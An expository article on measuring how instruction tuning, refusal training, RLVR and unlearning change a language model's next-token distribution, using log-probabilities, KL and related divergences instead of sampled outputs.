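# Using log-probabilities instead of sampled outputs to detect shallow behavioural changes in language models

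## What a language model computes and what an evaluator sees

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands. Given any text, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. These probabilities make up the next-token distribution. To write a reply, software picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

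Most people who test language models look only at the reply and note whether it was right, harmful, or a refusal. This discards nearly everything the model computed. Llama 1, which Meta released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so at each step it produces 32,000 numbers, one for each possible next token, and the reader sees only one token. The lost information matters most when someone has trained a model further and wants to know how deeply the training changed it. If the model no longer gives a certain answer, it may have lost all tendency to give it, or the answer may only have gone from most likely to second most likely. The probabilities differ between these cases even when the reply is the same.

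### Logits and log-probabilities

The model does not produce probabilities directly. It first gives each token in the vocabulary a raw score, the logit, which can be any real number. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If z(v) is the logit of token v, its probability is

P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)),

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1. There is a toy case in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026): after "The dog chased", a model with a vocabulary of only three tokens gives "cat" a logit of 2.0, "ball" 1.0 and "car" 0.1. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, and the probabilities come out at 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099.

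The log-probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of a probability, measured in nats. For the three tokens above, the log-probabilities are about -0.42, -1.42 and -2.32. A certain outcome has a log-probability of 0, and any less likely outcome has a negative one. Each tenfold drop in probability lowers the log-probability by about 2.3 nats, whether the drop is from 0.5 to 0.05 or from one in a million to one in ten million, so the scale suits rare outputs. Logits differ from log-probabilities only by a constant that all tokens share (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*), so adding 5 to every logit changes no probability. A single logit therefore means little by itself, unlike a log-probability, which has the same meaning in any model.

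The softmax gives every token a nonzero probability in the next-token distribution, because an exponential is never zero. It is therefore more useful to ask how improbable a word is than whether the model can produce it. A high probability does not make a statement true. Aboulalaâ reads it as a sign that a text is typical of the language, since nothing in the training objective refers to the world.

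### Generating a text and scoring a text

The chain rule gives the probability of a whole text as the probability of the first token given the prompt, times the probability of the second token given the prompt and the first token, and so on. The log-probability of the text is therefore the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. A three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 has probability 0.04, and its log-probability is -0.69 - 0.22 - 2.30, or about -3.2 nats.

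An evaluator can write down the full distribution over the next token, but not the distribution over whole texts, because there are too many possible texts. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^225 possible texts of fifty tokens. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) observe in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* that the count soon exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. The two practical ways to study the distribution are to generate some texts and look at them, and to pick a text and compute its probability.

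Generating text requires a rule for choosing each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Evaluators like it because it gives the same text every time (in principle), but that text may be very unlikely. If the most probable token has probability 0.45 at each of ten steps, the greedy text has probability 0.45^10, or about 1 in 2,900. A user who samples tokens from the model's distribution will almost never see it.

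Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, usually after some adjustment. One adjustment is temperature, a number T by which the software divides every logit before the softmax. In the toy case a temperature of 0.5 raises "cat" from 0.66 to about 0.86, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to about 0.50. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Another adjustment is top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, drops the rest and rescales what remains. With p at 0.9, "cat" and "ball" together just reach the threshold, so "car", which had almost a one in ten chance, now has none. (Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens instead.)

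Developers cut the tail to keep chatbots coherent. Aboulalaâ supposes that implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step. A model that samples 500 tokens from the full distribution is then almost certain to pick at least one of them, and everything it writes afterwards builds on the mistake. But weakened behaviours also end up in the tail, so cutting it hides evidence an evaluator may be looking for.

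In teacher-forced scoring, the evaluator supplies a complete text instead of having the model generate one. The model processes the text once, and at each position the evaluator reads off the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the log-probability of the text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to test whether models can reproduce passages from their training data. Given the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 1 produced a close but inexact continuation under greedy decoding, so a test for exact copying would have recorded a failure. Scoring the true continuation, with the model restricted to its 40 most probable tokens at each step, gave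 a probability of 0.143, which means that sampling under the same restriction would reproduce the passage word for word about one time in seven.

### Four ways to change a model

In most of the comparisons that follow, the base model has only been pretrained, which means it has learned only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers then train it further for several purposes.

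Instruction tuning trains the model on pairs of prompts and good responses, so that it answers a question instead of, say, adding more questions. The objective is still next-token prediction (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026), and only the data are different.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's traditional refusal training, in which the model either complies fully or refuses outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. With GPT-5, OpenAI began rewarding the most helpful answer its safety policy permits, so a recent model's safety training may aim at much more than an opening "I'm sorry".

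In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. The program scores each attempt by a fixed rule, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more probable.

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data, the forget set, while keeping its other abilities. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, say that the unlearned model's output distribution should be as close as possible to that of a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. The retrained model is the reference model for judging the result. By this standard, perfect unlearning gives the forgotten answer the same probability as the retrained model does, which need not be close to zero.

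### Three meanings of "shallow"

Researchers often call the effects of such training shallow or superficial, and they do not all mean the same thing.

Some researchers call a behavioural change "shallow" when it affects few token positions. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) uses "shallow safety alignment" to describe training that alters the base model's distribution mainly over the first few output tokens, just enough to start a refusal. *ShallowDefend* (2026) uses the term in the same sense and treats the concentration on early tokens as a known property of current models.

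Others use "shallow" to mean that training has only reordered tokens that were already likely. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had a tuned model write a reply by greedy decoding. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and recorded how it ranked the tuned model's token, which is the token's base rank. They call a position unshifted if the base rank is 1, since both models then prefer the same token. They call it marginal if the rank is 2 or 3, because the base model could easily have sampled the token anyway, and shifted if the rank is beyond 3.

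In work on unlearning, "shallow" concerns a model's knowledge. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) uses "shallow unlearning alignment" for a model that has learned not to output the target knowledge but still contains it. Ren and colleagues make the same distinction between suppression, where a model still encodes something but does not output it, and removal, where it no longer encodes it.

None of these properties implies another. A model that has truly lost one fact, such as a person's year of birth, may have a different distribution from the old model only at the token where the year would appear. By contrast, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, found unlearned models whose performance had collapsed on the forget set and on everything else. Brief further training restored it, so the knowledge was still there even though the models' output had changed almost everywhere.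 Reordering is also independent of position. A new house style could swap the first and second choices in every sentence, and a refusal could start with a token that the base model ranked in the thousands and leave all later positions unchanged.

A shallow change can also be important. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions and found that training barely changed most next-token distributions, and that the few larger changes accounted for the gains in mathematical reasoning.

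The superficial alignment hypothesis, which dates from 2023, uses "superficial" in another sense. It holds that a model gets nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mostly teaches it a format. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) argues that the hypothesis has no precise definition. Its supporters have variously pointed to how few examples the later training needs, how few parameters it has to change, and how far a good prompt can replace it. These all concern how little it takes to produce a change. They don't show where in the output the change appears, which log-probabilities can measure directly. Log-probabilities are weaker evidence about whether knowledge remains, since a model may encode an answer and still give it a very low probability.

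### A behaviour missing from 100 samples

Suppose a model answers a question about where somebody lives with the single token "Lyon" with probability 0.6. A developer then applies unlearning, which lowers the probability to 0.001. An evaluator who asked the question 100 times before the change would get "Lyon" about 60 times. In another 100 answers sampled after the change, there is about a 90% chance (0.999^100) that "Lyon" never appears. A model trained without any information about the person might produce the same result.

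Careful statistics cannot rescue the experiment. Scholten and colleagues propose reporting an upper bound on the probability of a leak, calculated from the number of leaks in the sample. For no leaks in 100 samples the bound, at 95% confidence, is about 3%. That is correct, and it is equally compatible with one in a thousand and one in a billion. More samples help slowly. By a formula that Cooper and colleagues give, an evaluator who wants a 95% chance of seeing "Lyon" even once needs about 3,000 samples, and one sighting is a poor estimate of a rate. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, put the general point this way: when a probability is well below 1/n, the average over n samples is nearly always zero, so it cannot separate 10^-10 from 10^-20. (They were studying rare inputs rather than random outputs, but the arithmetic is the same.)

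Greedy decoding does worse. It would return "Lyon" at a probability of 0.6, but never at 0.001, or even at 0.49 if another city had 0.51. Even so, *Leak@k* (November 2025) described most tests of unlearning as still relying on greedy decoding.

The log-probability separates the cases in a single run of the model. It was -0.5 before the change and is -6.9 after it. Had the probability dropped to one in a billion, it would be -20.7. The evaluator doesn't need to sample, and the tail cut-off has no effect on the reading if the evaluator takes the probabilities before the software applies it. Top-p sampling would usually exclude a token with a probability of 0.001, and then even a million samples would not contain it. A user with the same settings would not see it either, but settings are easy to change. Rare outputs also matter more as use grows. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation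 in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for wanting better estimates of rare failures. If people ask a question a million times, a one-in-a-thousand answer comes up about a thousand times.

To tell whether -6.9 is a trace of the old knowledge, the evaluator also needs the log-probability from a reference model that never saw the person's data. A uniform guess over 32,000 tokens would give each a log-probability of -10.4, so "Lyon" is about thirty times likelier than chance. But Lyon is a large city, and the reference model might also give it a probability of 0.001 as a reasonable guess. In that case the unlearning has worked perfectly. If the reference model gives "Lyon" one in a million, the unlearned model retains some of the old knowledge. Samples of ordinary size would not be enough to estimate either model's probability.

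The example is easy because the answer is one token. A refusal or a piece of dangerous advice can be worded in many ways, and the probability of any one wording may be tiny even when the behaviour as a whole is common.

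## Ways to measure the distance between two output distributions

Comparing the probability of "Lyon" before and after unlearning takes one subtraction, because the evaluator knows which token matters. Usually the evaluator doesn't know which token matters and has to compare two whole distributions at every position in a text. Researchers have about ten ways to express this comparison as a number, and a change that is large by one measure can be zero by another.

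A five-token vocabulary is enough to show this. P is the original model's next-token distribution, and Q is the distribution after one of three changes.

| Token | Original (P) | Change A | Change B | Change C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.4646 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.4444 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.0606 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.009 | 0.03 | 0.0303 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |

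Change A greatly raises the probability of the most likely token. Change B swaps the probabilities of the first two tokens. Change C makes the last token a thousand times less likely and rescales the other four so that the probabilities still add up to 1.

### Measures of rank

Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which the two models have the same most probable token. (Its complement is the flip rate.) This measure doesn't register A or C, but it treats B as the largest possible change at one position, although B moves only 2% of the probability. The top two tokens of P are only 0.044 nats apart, and such near-ties are common in practice. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 19 open models with compressed copies of themselves. The models ran in bf16, a 16-bit number format that rounds logits to steps of 0.0625 to 0.25 nats,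 and the top two tokens tied exactly at a median of about 1.2% of greedy steps. In that format, rounding alone could decide which of P's top two tokens comes first.

In Change B, the new top token has a base rank of 2, meaning that the original model ranked it second. This rank doesn't show how likely the token was. The second-ranked token has a probability of 0.44 in P, but would have only 0.07 if the original model had looked like A. Lin and colleagues also report the original model's probability for the tuned model's token, which does show how likely it was.

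Top-k overlap is the number of tokens that are among the k most probable tokens in both models, divided by k. For k = 2, it is 1 after all three changes. It helps detect whether training has brought in new candidates because it ignores their order, but it also ignores how much probability each candidate has.

### Measures of the whole distribution

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence takes every token into account:

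KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) log(P(v) / Q(v)).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖Q) compares two models' next-token distributions, P and Q. It is the log-probability of a token under P minus its log-probability under Q, averaged over tokens drawn from P. It is zero only if the distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit. KL(Q‖P) swaps the two distributions, so it averages over tokens drawn from Q, and it usually has a different value.

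For Change A, KL(Q‖P) is about 0.44 nats and KL(P‖Q) about 0.63. In the first figure, the top token contributes 0.90 × log(0.90/0.46), or 0.60, and the four tokens that lost probability contribute −0.16. Change B has a KL of about 0.0009 in both directions, some 500 times smaller than A's 0.44, yet B is the only one of the three changes that alters the greedy output.

Change C shows why the direction matters. KL(P‖Q) is about 0.06, because it weights the thousandfold drop in the last token's probability by the original 1%, which adds 0.01 × ln 1000, or about 0.069, to the sum. KL(Q‖P) weights the same drop by only 0.00001, so its value of about 0.01 comes almost entirely from the slight rise of the other four tokens. An evaluator should therefore put the original model first if they suspect that training has suppressed something, and the changed model first if they suspect that it has added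 something. If Q gave the last token a probability of zero, KL(P‖Q) would be infinite.

The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids infinities by comparing each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is the same in both directions and never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats. *Sparse but Critical* uses it for these reasons and because it is still defined when only part of each distribution is available. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), which compares models with their compressed versions, adds that mismatches on improbable tokens can dominate KL. That is a fair objection to KL when comparing two models' typical outputs. When looking for a suppressed behaviour, however, those mismatches may be the evidence, and they barely affect JS, which is 0.12 for Change A and 0.003 for Change C.

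Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences, ½ Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|. It equals the share of probability that must move between tokens to turn P into Q, which is 0.44 for A, 0.02 for B and 0.01 for C. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts tokens and a large one accepts or rejects them. Under sampling, the chance of acceptance is exactly 1 minus the total variation. Felicio also proves that the top token can change only if the total variation is at least half the gap between the original's top two probabilities. For P the gap is 0.02, so a total variation of 0.01 could be enough.

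Entropy, H(P) = −Σ P(v) log P(v), describes a single distribution rather than the distance between two. It is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. Change A lowers the entropy from 1.04 nats to 0.41 because it concentrates the distribution. Change B leaves the entropy unchanged, since entropy doesn't depend on which token has which probability. Researchers use entropy to find out whether training has altered positions where the base model's entropy was high or positions where it was low.

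### One token, or one text

The log-ratio of a single token is log Q(v) − log P(v). For the last token it is −2.3 after Change A, 0 after B and −6.9 after C. This is the only measure by which C is the largest change. However, the evaluator has to know which token to look at, and a large log-ratio for a very improbable token may have no practical effect. For example, the log-ratio is also −6.9 when a token's probability falls from one in a billion to one in a trillion.

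| Measure | Change A | Change B | Change C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same top token | yes | no | yes |
| Base rank of the new top token | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| KL(P‖Q), nats | 0.63 | 0.0009 | 0.06 |
| KL(Q‖P), nats | 0.44 | 0.0009 | 0.01 |
| JS divergence, nats | 0.12 | 0.0002 | 0.003 |
| Total variation | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Entropy after the change, nats | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.99 |
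| Log-ratio of token 5 | −2.3 | 0 | −6.9 |

Whether B or C is larger depends on the measure. C is much larger than B by KL divergence, but B is twice as large as C by total variation.

The same subtraction works for a fixed text. An evaluator scores the text under each model and divides the log-probability by the number of tokens to get the average log-probability per token (perplexity is the exponential of the negative of this average). This needs only one number per position from each model, but it covers only the tokens in the text. If the text continues with token 1, Change A raises the log-probability from −0.78 to −0.11. If it continues with token 2, the log-probability falls from −0.82 to −2.66. Over a long text, such rises and falls can cancel, so the average can stay the same despite large changes at many positions. It is therefore better to look at the differences position by position.

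A distance also doesn't measure whether the changed model is better or worse. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues, 2024) separated measures of capability, such as accuracy, from measures of distance, such as KL and the share of benchmark answers that switch between right and wrong. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely the two are related in 28 compressed versions of the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Across all 28, versions with a higher KL tended to have lower benchmark scores (a rank correlation of −0.72), but among the 17 closest to the original the correlation was zero. In those 17, KL was strongly correlated with how many answers changed (0.94) but had little to do with whether they changed for the better.

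### Whose text to use

All of these measures compare next-token distributions after some given text, which the evaluator has to choose. Lin and colleagues and *Sparse but Critical* both use what the changed model writes. The comparison then shows how far the base model would have to move at each step to produce the same reply, but it gives less information about what the changed model has stopped writing. If the changed model refuses, for instance, the answer the base model would have given appears only as an alternative at the first few positions, and after "I'm sorry, but I can't" both models may well predict the same words. To find out how likely the old answer still is, the evaluator has to supply that answer and score it.

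Felicio used the original model's greedy text to find out which of that model's choices a compressed copy would change. This didn't work for base models, which fall into loops under greedy decoding, so Felicio scored natural text for them instead.

A third option is a large set of texts that neither model wrote. Oyama and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, represent each model by its log-probabilities on the same texts, so that models with different architectures can be compared. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, apply this to 10,000 passages from the Pile, a public collection of training text. They subtract each model's average over the texts and each text's average over the models. Half the mean squared difference between two models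 is then an estimate of the KL between them. (The subtraction also discards any change that lowers the log-probability of every text equally.)

The median estimate for 66 pairs of base and fine-tuned models was 0.40 bits per byte of text. For a different set of 50 models, storing the weights in 8 bits instead of 16 or more gave 0.44. By this measure, fine-tuning moved a model about as far as rounding its weights did, which is surprising because chat models behave very differently from their base models. A likely reason is that little of the Pile looks like a conversation with an assistant. Kishino and colleagues got nearly the same figures from other random samples of the Pile, but they did not test other kinds of text.

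*Model-diff* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) takes its texts from both of the models being compared. The method searches for token sequences to which model A assigns fairly high probability and scores them under model B, then does the reverse. The paper gives the example of one model tuned on code and another tuned on mathematics. The line "i=i+1" is ordinary code but a false equation, so only the code model is likely to generate it, and an evaluator who took texts only from the mathematics model would miss the difference. The search takes more compute than scoring an existing text.

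### Averages and sums over positions

Most reports give the KL averaged over all positions. Suppose two changed models each have an average KL of 0.01 nats from the original over a text of 1,000 tokens. The first has a KL of 0.01 nats at every position, while the second matches the original except at one position, where the KL is 10 nats. Felicio found that for small changes the total variation is roughly half the square root of the KL, so the first model has a total variation of about 0.05 at every position. The second has a total variation of at most 1 at its one changed position, so its average is at most 0.001. The first model has therefore changed at least about fifty times as much as the second in average total variation, even though their average KL is the same.

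Real texts show a milder version of this effect. In mathematics problems, most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence, whereas in natural text the divergence is more evenly spread. Felicio compared 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of the 19 models and found that the flip rate was close to the average total variation throughout, with a median ratio of 1.05. KL was a less reliable predictor of the flip rate across different models and texts. Among pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10%, the copy with the lower KL had more flips in 11% of cases, compared with 1% for total variation. Within one model and one text, ranking copies by KL almost never gave the wrong order. Felicio warns that these results may not hold for fine-tuning, because they come from compression, which disturbs logits much as random noise would.

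Fine-tuning targets particular behaviours, so its effects are likely to be uneven across positions. It is safest to report the whole spread of values, or at least the median, the upper percentiles and the share of positions above some threshold. *Sparse but Critical* counts a position as highly divergent if its JS divergence is above 0.1. Change A would just exceed this threshold, but Change B would not, even though it alters the greedy choice.

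For a whole text the right operation is a sum. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, use the following identity for two models P and Q:

KL over whole texts = the average, over texts drawn from P, of Σ KL(P‖Q) at each position.

A KL(P‖Q) that averages only 0.01 nats per position adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens. A typical text from P is then about 150 times as probable under P as under Q, so one text is often enough to tell which model wrote it. The sum estimates the KL between the two models' distributions over texts only if the texts are sampled from P. Summing KL(P‖Q) along text from Q, or along greedy text, gives a different quantity, though it may still be useful.

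Evaluators cannot enumerate all texts, so they estimate the average from a sample. The simplest estimate takes log P − log Q for each sampled text, and it can be negative even though the true KL cannot. Amini and colleagues instead compute the exact KL over the vocabulary at each position and sum the results. This estimate is never negative, and it takes little extra computation because the model has already computed the probabilities. They tested it on a GPT-2 model before and after tuning it to write positive film reviews, where the KL was 6.76 nats. With one sampled text per prompt, the standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11, about the same reduction as doubling the sample would give. A popular correction that also prevents negative estimates did much worse, giving 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The tuned model occasionally wrote a negative review to which the original model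 assigned a far higher probability, and a few such texts distorted the average.

### Cutting off the tail

Nikolić and colleagues calculate that storing the full distribution at one position takes about 485 kilobytes for a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, while storing only the 60 most probable tokens takes 480 bytes. Over a million positions, that is roughly 500 gigabytes compared with half a gigabyte. Many researchers therefore keep only the top tokens, and how they treat the remaining tokens can determine the result.

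Some drop the rest and rescale the top tokens to add up to 1. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) objects that this inflates every probability that remains. *RELAY* (2026) works out exactly what it hides. Let K be the set of tokens kept, a the total probability that P gives to K, and b the total that Q gives to it. Then

KL(P‖Q) = KL(a‖b) + a × KL within K + (1 − a) × KL outside K,

where KL(a‖b) compares only the chances of landing in K at all. A rescaled top-k measure keeps the KL within K and loses the other two terms. In the five-token example, keeping the top four tokens makes Change C vanish. The four have kept their proportions, so the KL within K is exactly zero, and the entire 0.06 nats is in KL(a‖b).

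The remedy is to also store the total probability of all tokens outside K and treat it as the probability of a single token. This restores KL(a‖b) and loses only the differences within the tail. Felicio did this with the top 64 tokens, and the full KL was typically only 0.3% larger. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how cues about a user's identity alter a model's predictions. In the strongly affected cases inspected, the top 20 tokens accounted for more than 90% of the JS divergence. A truncated measure is therefore usually adequate for the overall distance, but it can't show the probability of a forgotten answer that now ranks 500th, because that token's probability is included only in the total.

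Top-p truncation can also make a change look bigger. With p at 0.9, the original distribution keeps its first two tokens and Change A keeps only the first. KL(P‖Q) becomes infinite, and the JS divergence rises from 0.12 to 0.21. *Sparse but Critical* truncates this way to compare the models as users would sample from them, and checks that its main results also hold without truncation.

Rounding limits how small a KL divergence can be measured reliably. For small changes to the logits, KL shrinks with the square of the change, so it soon becomes smaller than the rounding errors in the terms that make it up. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, tested the formulas in PyTorch. For simple distributions, over 85% of the results were off by at least 1% once the true KL was near 10^-7 in 32-bit arithmetic, or near 0.001 in 16-bit. Change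 B's KL of 0.0009 would therefore be in doubt in 16-bit. Users usually set negative KL values to zero, but this leaves the positive errors in place. Yang and colleagues recommend a formula that works directly from the logits, because the precision lost in rounding the log-probabilities can't be recovered later.

### What log-probabilities save

Suppose a model gives a certain one-token answer with probability 0.30, and after some change the probability is 0.32. An evaluator who can only sample has to compare two observed frequencies. For a test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the standard formula gives

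n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.32 × 0.68) / 0.02²,

or about 8,400 samples from each model. Halving the gap, to 0.30 against 0.31, raises this to about 33,000. With log-probabilities the evaluator runs each model once and reads off −1.20 and −1.14, exact apart from numerical noise, which can make a served model return slightly different values each time.

A benchmark score is uncertain both because its questions are a sample of those one might have asked and because each answer is a random draw. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that using the probability of the correct answer as the score removes the second source of uncertainty. If the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, this lowers the variance of the average score by two thirds compared with grading one sampled answer per question. Sampling two answers per question lowers it by a third, and sampling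 four lowers it by half. More samples bring the reduction closer to two thirds but never reach it. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, cite this reduction as one reason outside evaluators need next-token probabilities.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the randomness of sampling. On true-or-false questions with the same even spread of difficulty, each score becomes 0 or 1 depending on which answer is more likely, and the total variance is the same as with one sampled answer. The average can also shift. If the probability of the correct answer ranges evenly from one third to 1, a temperature of zero gives an average of 75% when the true average is 67%.

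Using log-probabilities removes the need for sampling entirely only when the model gives its answer first. When a model reasons for several hundred tokens before it answers, the probability of the final token depends on the sampled reasoning, so the evaluator has to sample many chains of reasoning and average over them.

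## How much instruction tuning and refusal training change the next-token distribution

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on just 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses and got a capable assistant, LIMA. This led them to propose the superficial alignment hypothesis. Alignment here means instruction tuning, often followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes the replies people prefer more probable. LIMA was indirect evidence for the hypothesis, because a small amount of data can still change a model a lot. Comparing next-token distributions before and after alignment measures the change directly.

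### The first token-by-token comparison

Lin and colleagues applied their base-rank method to three pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters each. Llama-2-chat had gone through instruction tuning and RLHF, while Vicuna (built on Llama-2) and Mistral-Instruct had gone through only instruction tuning.

Over 1,000 prompts, the base model ranked 77.7% of Llama-2-chat's tokens first, 14.5% second or third, and 7.8% lower. The paper puts the share of these lower-ranked, or "shifted", tokens at 5% to 7% for all three model pairs, slightly below its own figure for Llama-2-chat. That range implies that the base model's top three included roughly 93% to 95% of the tuned model's tokens in the other two pairs.

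The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic words, such as "Thank", "Here", "However" and the start of "Remember", or parts of refusals and warnings, such as "cannot" and "sorry". Facts were mostly at unshifted positions. In one reply whose key answer was "Chihuahua", the base model also ranked that word first, along with most of the details about the dog's size. The differences faded as the reply went on. After about five tokens, the tuned model's tokens ranked better than fifth on average in the base model's predictions, and towards the end the base model gave them a probability close to 1.

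A whole reply can be very unlikely under the base model even if only a small share of its tokens are shifted. With Llama-2-chat's shares, a 200-token reply has about 16 tokens that the base model ranks fourth or lower, each with a base probability of at most 1/4, and about 29 that it ranks second or third, each with a probability of at most 1/2. Even if every other token were certain, the base model would write that exact reply less than once in 10^18 samples. This doesn't prove that the base model lacks the knowledge, because it could give the same information in other words. But the agreement at later positions depends on the tuned model having written the earlier tokens. Lin and colleagues note that the base model can fluently continue from "Thank you for asking! The". Without such an opening, it may repeat the question or add new ones.

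"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" tested whether a base model needs tuning at all by giving it a prompt, called URIAL, that contains three example conversations in an assistant's style. In its evaluation, base models with this prompt matched or surpassed Mistral-Instruct and the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat. This supports the hypothesis more directly than the token ranks do, because the base model had to write its own answers.

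The shares have held up surprisingly well. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the same three classes to models trained on reasoning and mathematics. After supervised fine-tuning, 78.9% of positions were unshifted and 5.5% shifted, close to the figures for Llama-2-chat three years earlier. (Reinforcement learning changed fewer positions still.)

### What the top token leaves out

Base rank doesn't detect a change like A in the five-token example, which raised the top token's probability from 0.46 to 0.90. A user who samples would notice the change, because the other tokens together used to come up more than half the time and now come up one time in ten.

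*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures how concentrated the next-token distribution is using the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per generated token. This is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. It is 1 if every token is certain, and 10 if the model always chooses among ten equally likely tokens. The study compared base and aligned versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3 models, from 8 to 70 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions, constrained writing, news and stories. Alignment lowered the branching factor from about 2.8 to about 1.5.

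*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a thesis that includes this study, reports that base models begin with many plausible continuations and that alignment sharply concentrates the probability on fewer of them near the start. Step-by-step reasoning extends this concentration to later positions. Early positions therefore change most by this measure too, but the change is larger than the share of unshifted tokens would suggest, because alignment makes many of the base model's alternatives unlikely even where it keeps the base model's first choice.

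Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, examined whether useful answers disappear along with those alternatives, using Llama-2's 7-billion-parameter base and chat models. They sampled five answers to each of 434 questions on disputed topics and 50 open-ended questions from LIMA's data. Alignment made answers to the same question much more alike. On the disputed questions, the average vocabulary overlap between two answers rose from 0.17 to 0.36, where 1 means that they use the same set of words.

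The answers also became about eleven times as long, and one chat model answer often covered as much as several from the base model. On disputed questions, most of the base model's answers took one side, while the chat model usually presented both. Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how much of each base answer the chat model's answer covered, and how helpful the base answer was. Base answers with a lot of uncovered content tended to be unhelpful. Comparing samples alone would have suggested that the chat model had lost viewpoints, when much of the variety now appeared within each answer.

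Lake and colleagues asked whether aligned models write anything that base models can't. They prompted base models with example answers and with hints about the content of the aligned model's answer. The base models' answers were as similar to the aligned model's as two of the aligned model's answers are to each other. The hints weaken this result somewhat, because alignment might partly teach a model what to say. Still, the result shows that base models can produce such answers without any change to their weights.

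### How small a change is enough

Another way to test the hypothesis is to make a limited change to a base model and see how much of the aligned behaviour it reproduces. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) changed only the last step, where a matrix turns the model's internal state into one logit per token, and left all earlier computation the same. If this change reproduces the aligned behaviour, alignment could consist of choosing different words from the same internal state.

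By this test, a significant part of alignment is superficial, particularly in safety and avoiding toxic language. Tasks that require reasoning or understanding context depend on more than this superficial part. Chen and colleagues also transferred the superficial part from a small model to a larger one, and used it to restore alignment in a model that had lost it.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that there is no reason to restrict "superficial" to what a change in the last layer can do. They propose to measure how much information an adaptation needs. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

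C(T, δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program that reaches a score of δ on T given access to θ.

The program for a task may contain a prompt, training examples or new weights, and these can all be compared by measuring the program's length in bits. Under the superficial alignment hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one if a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so the experiments give upper bounds.

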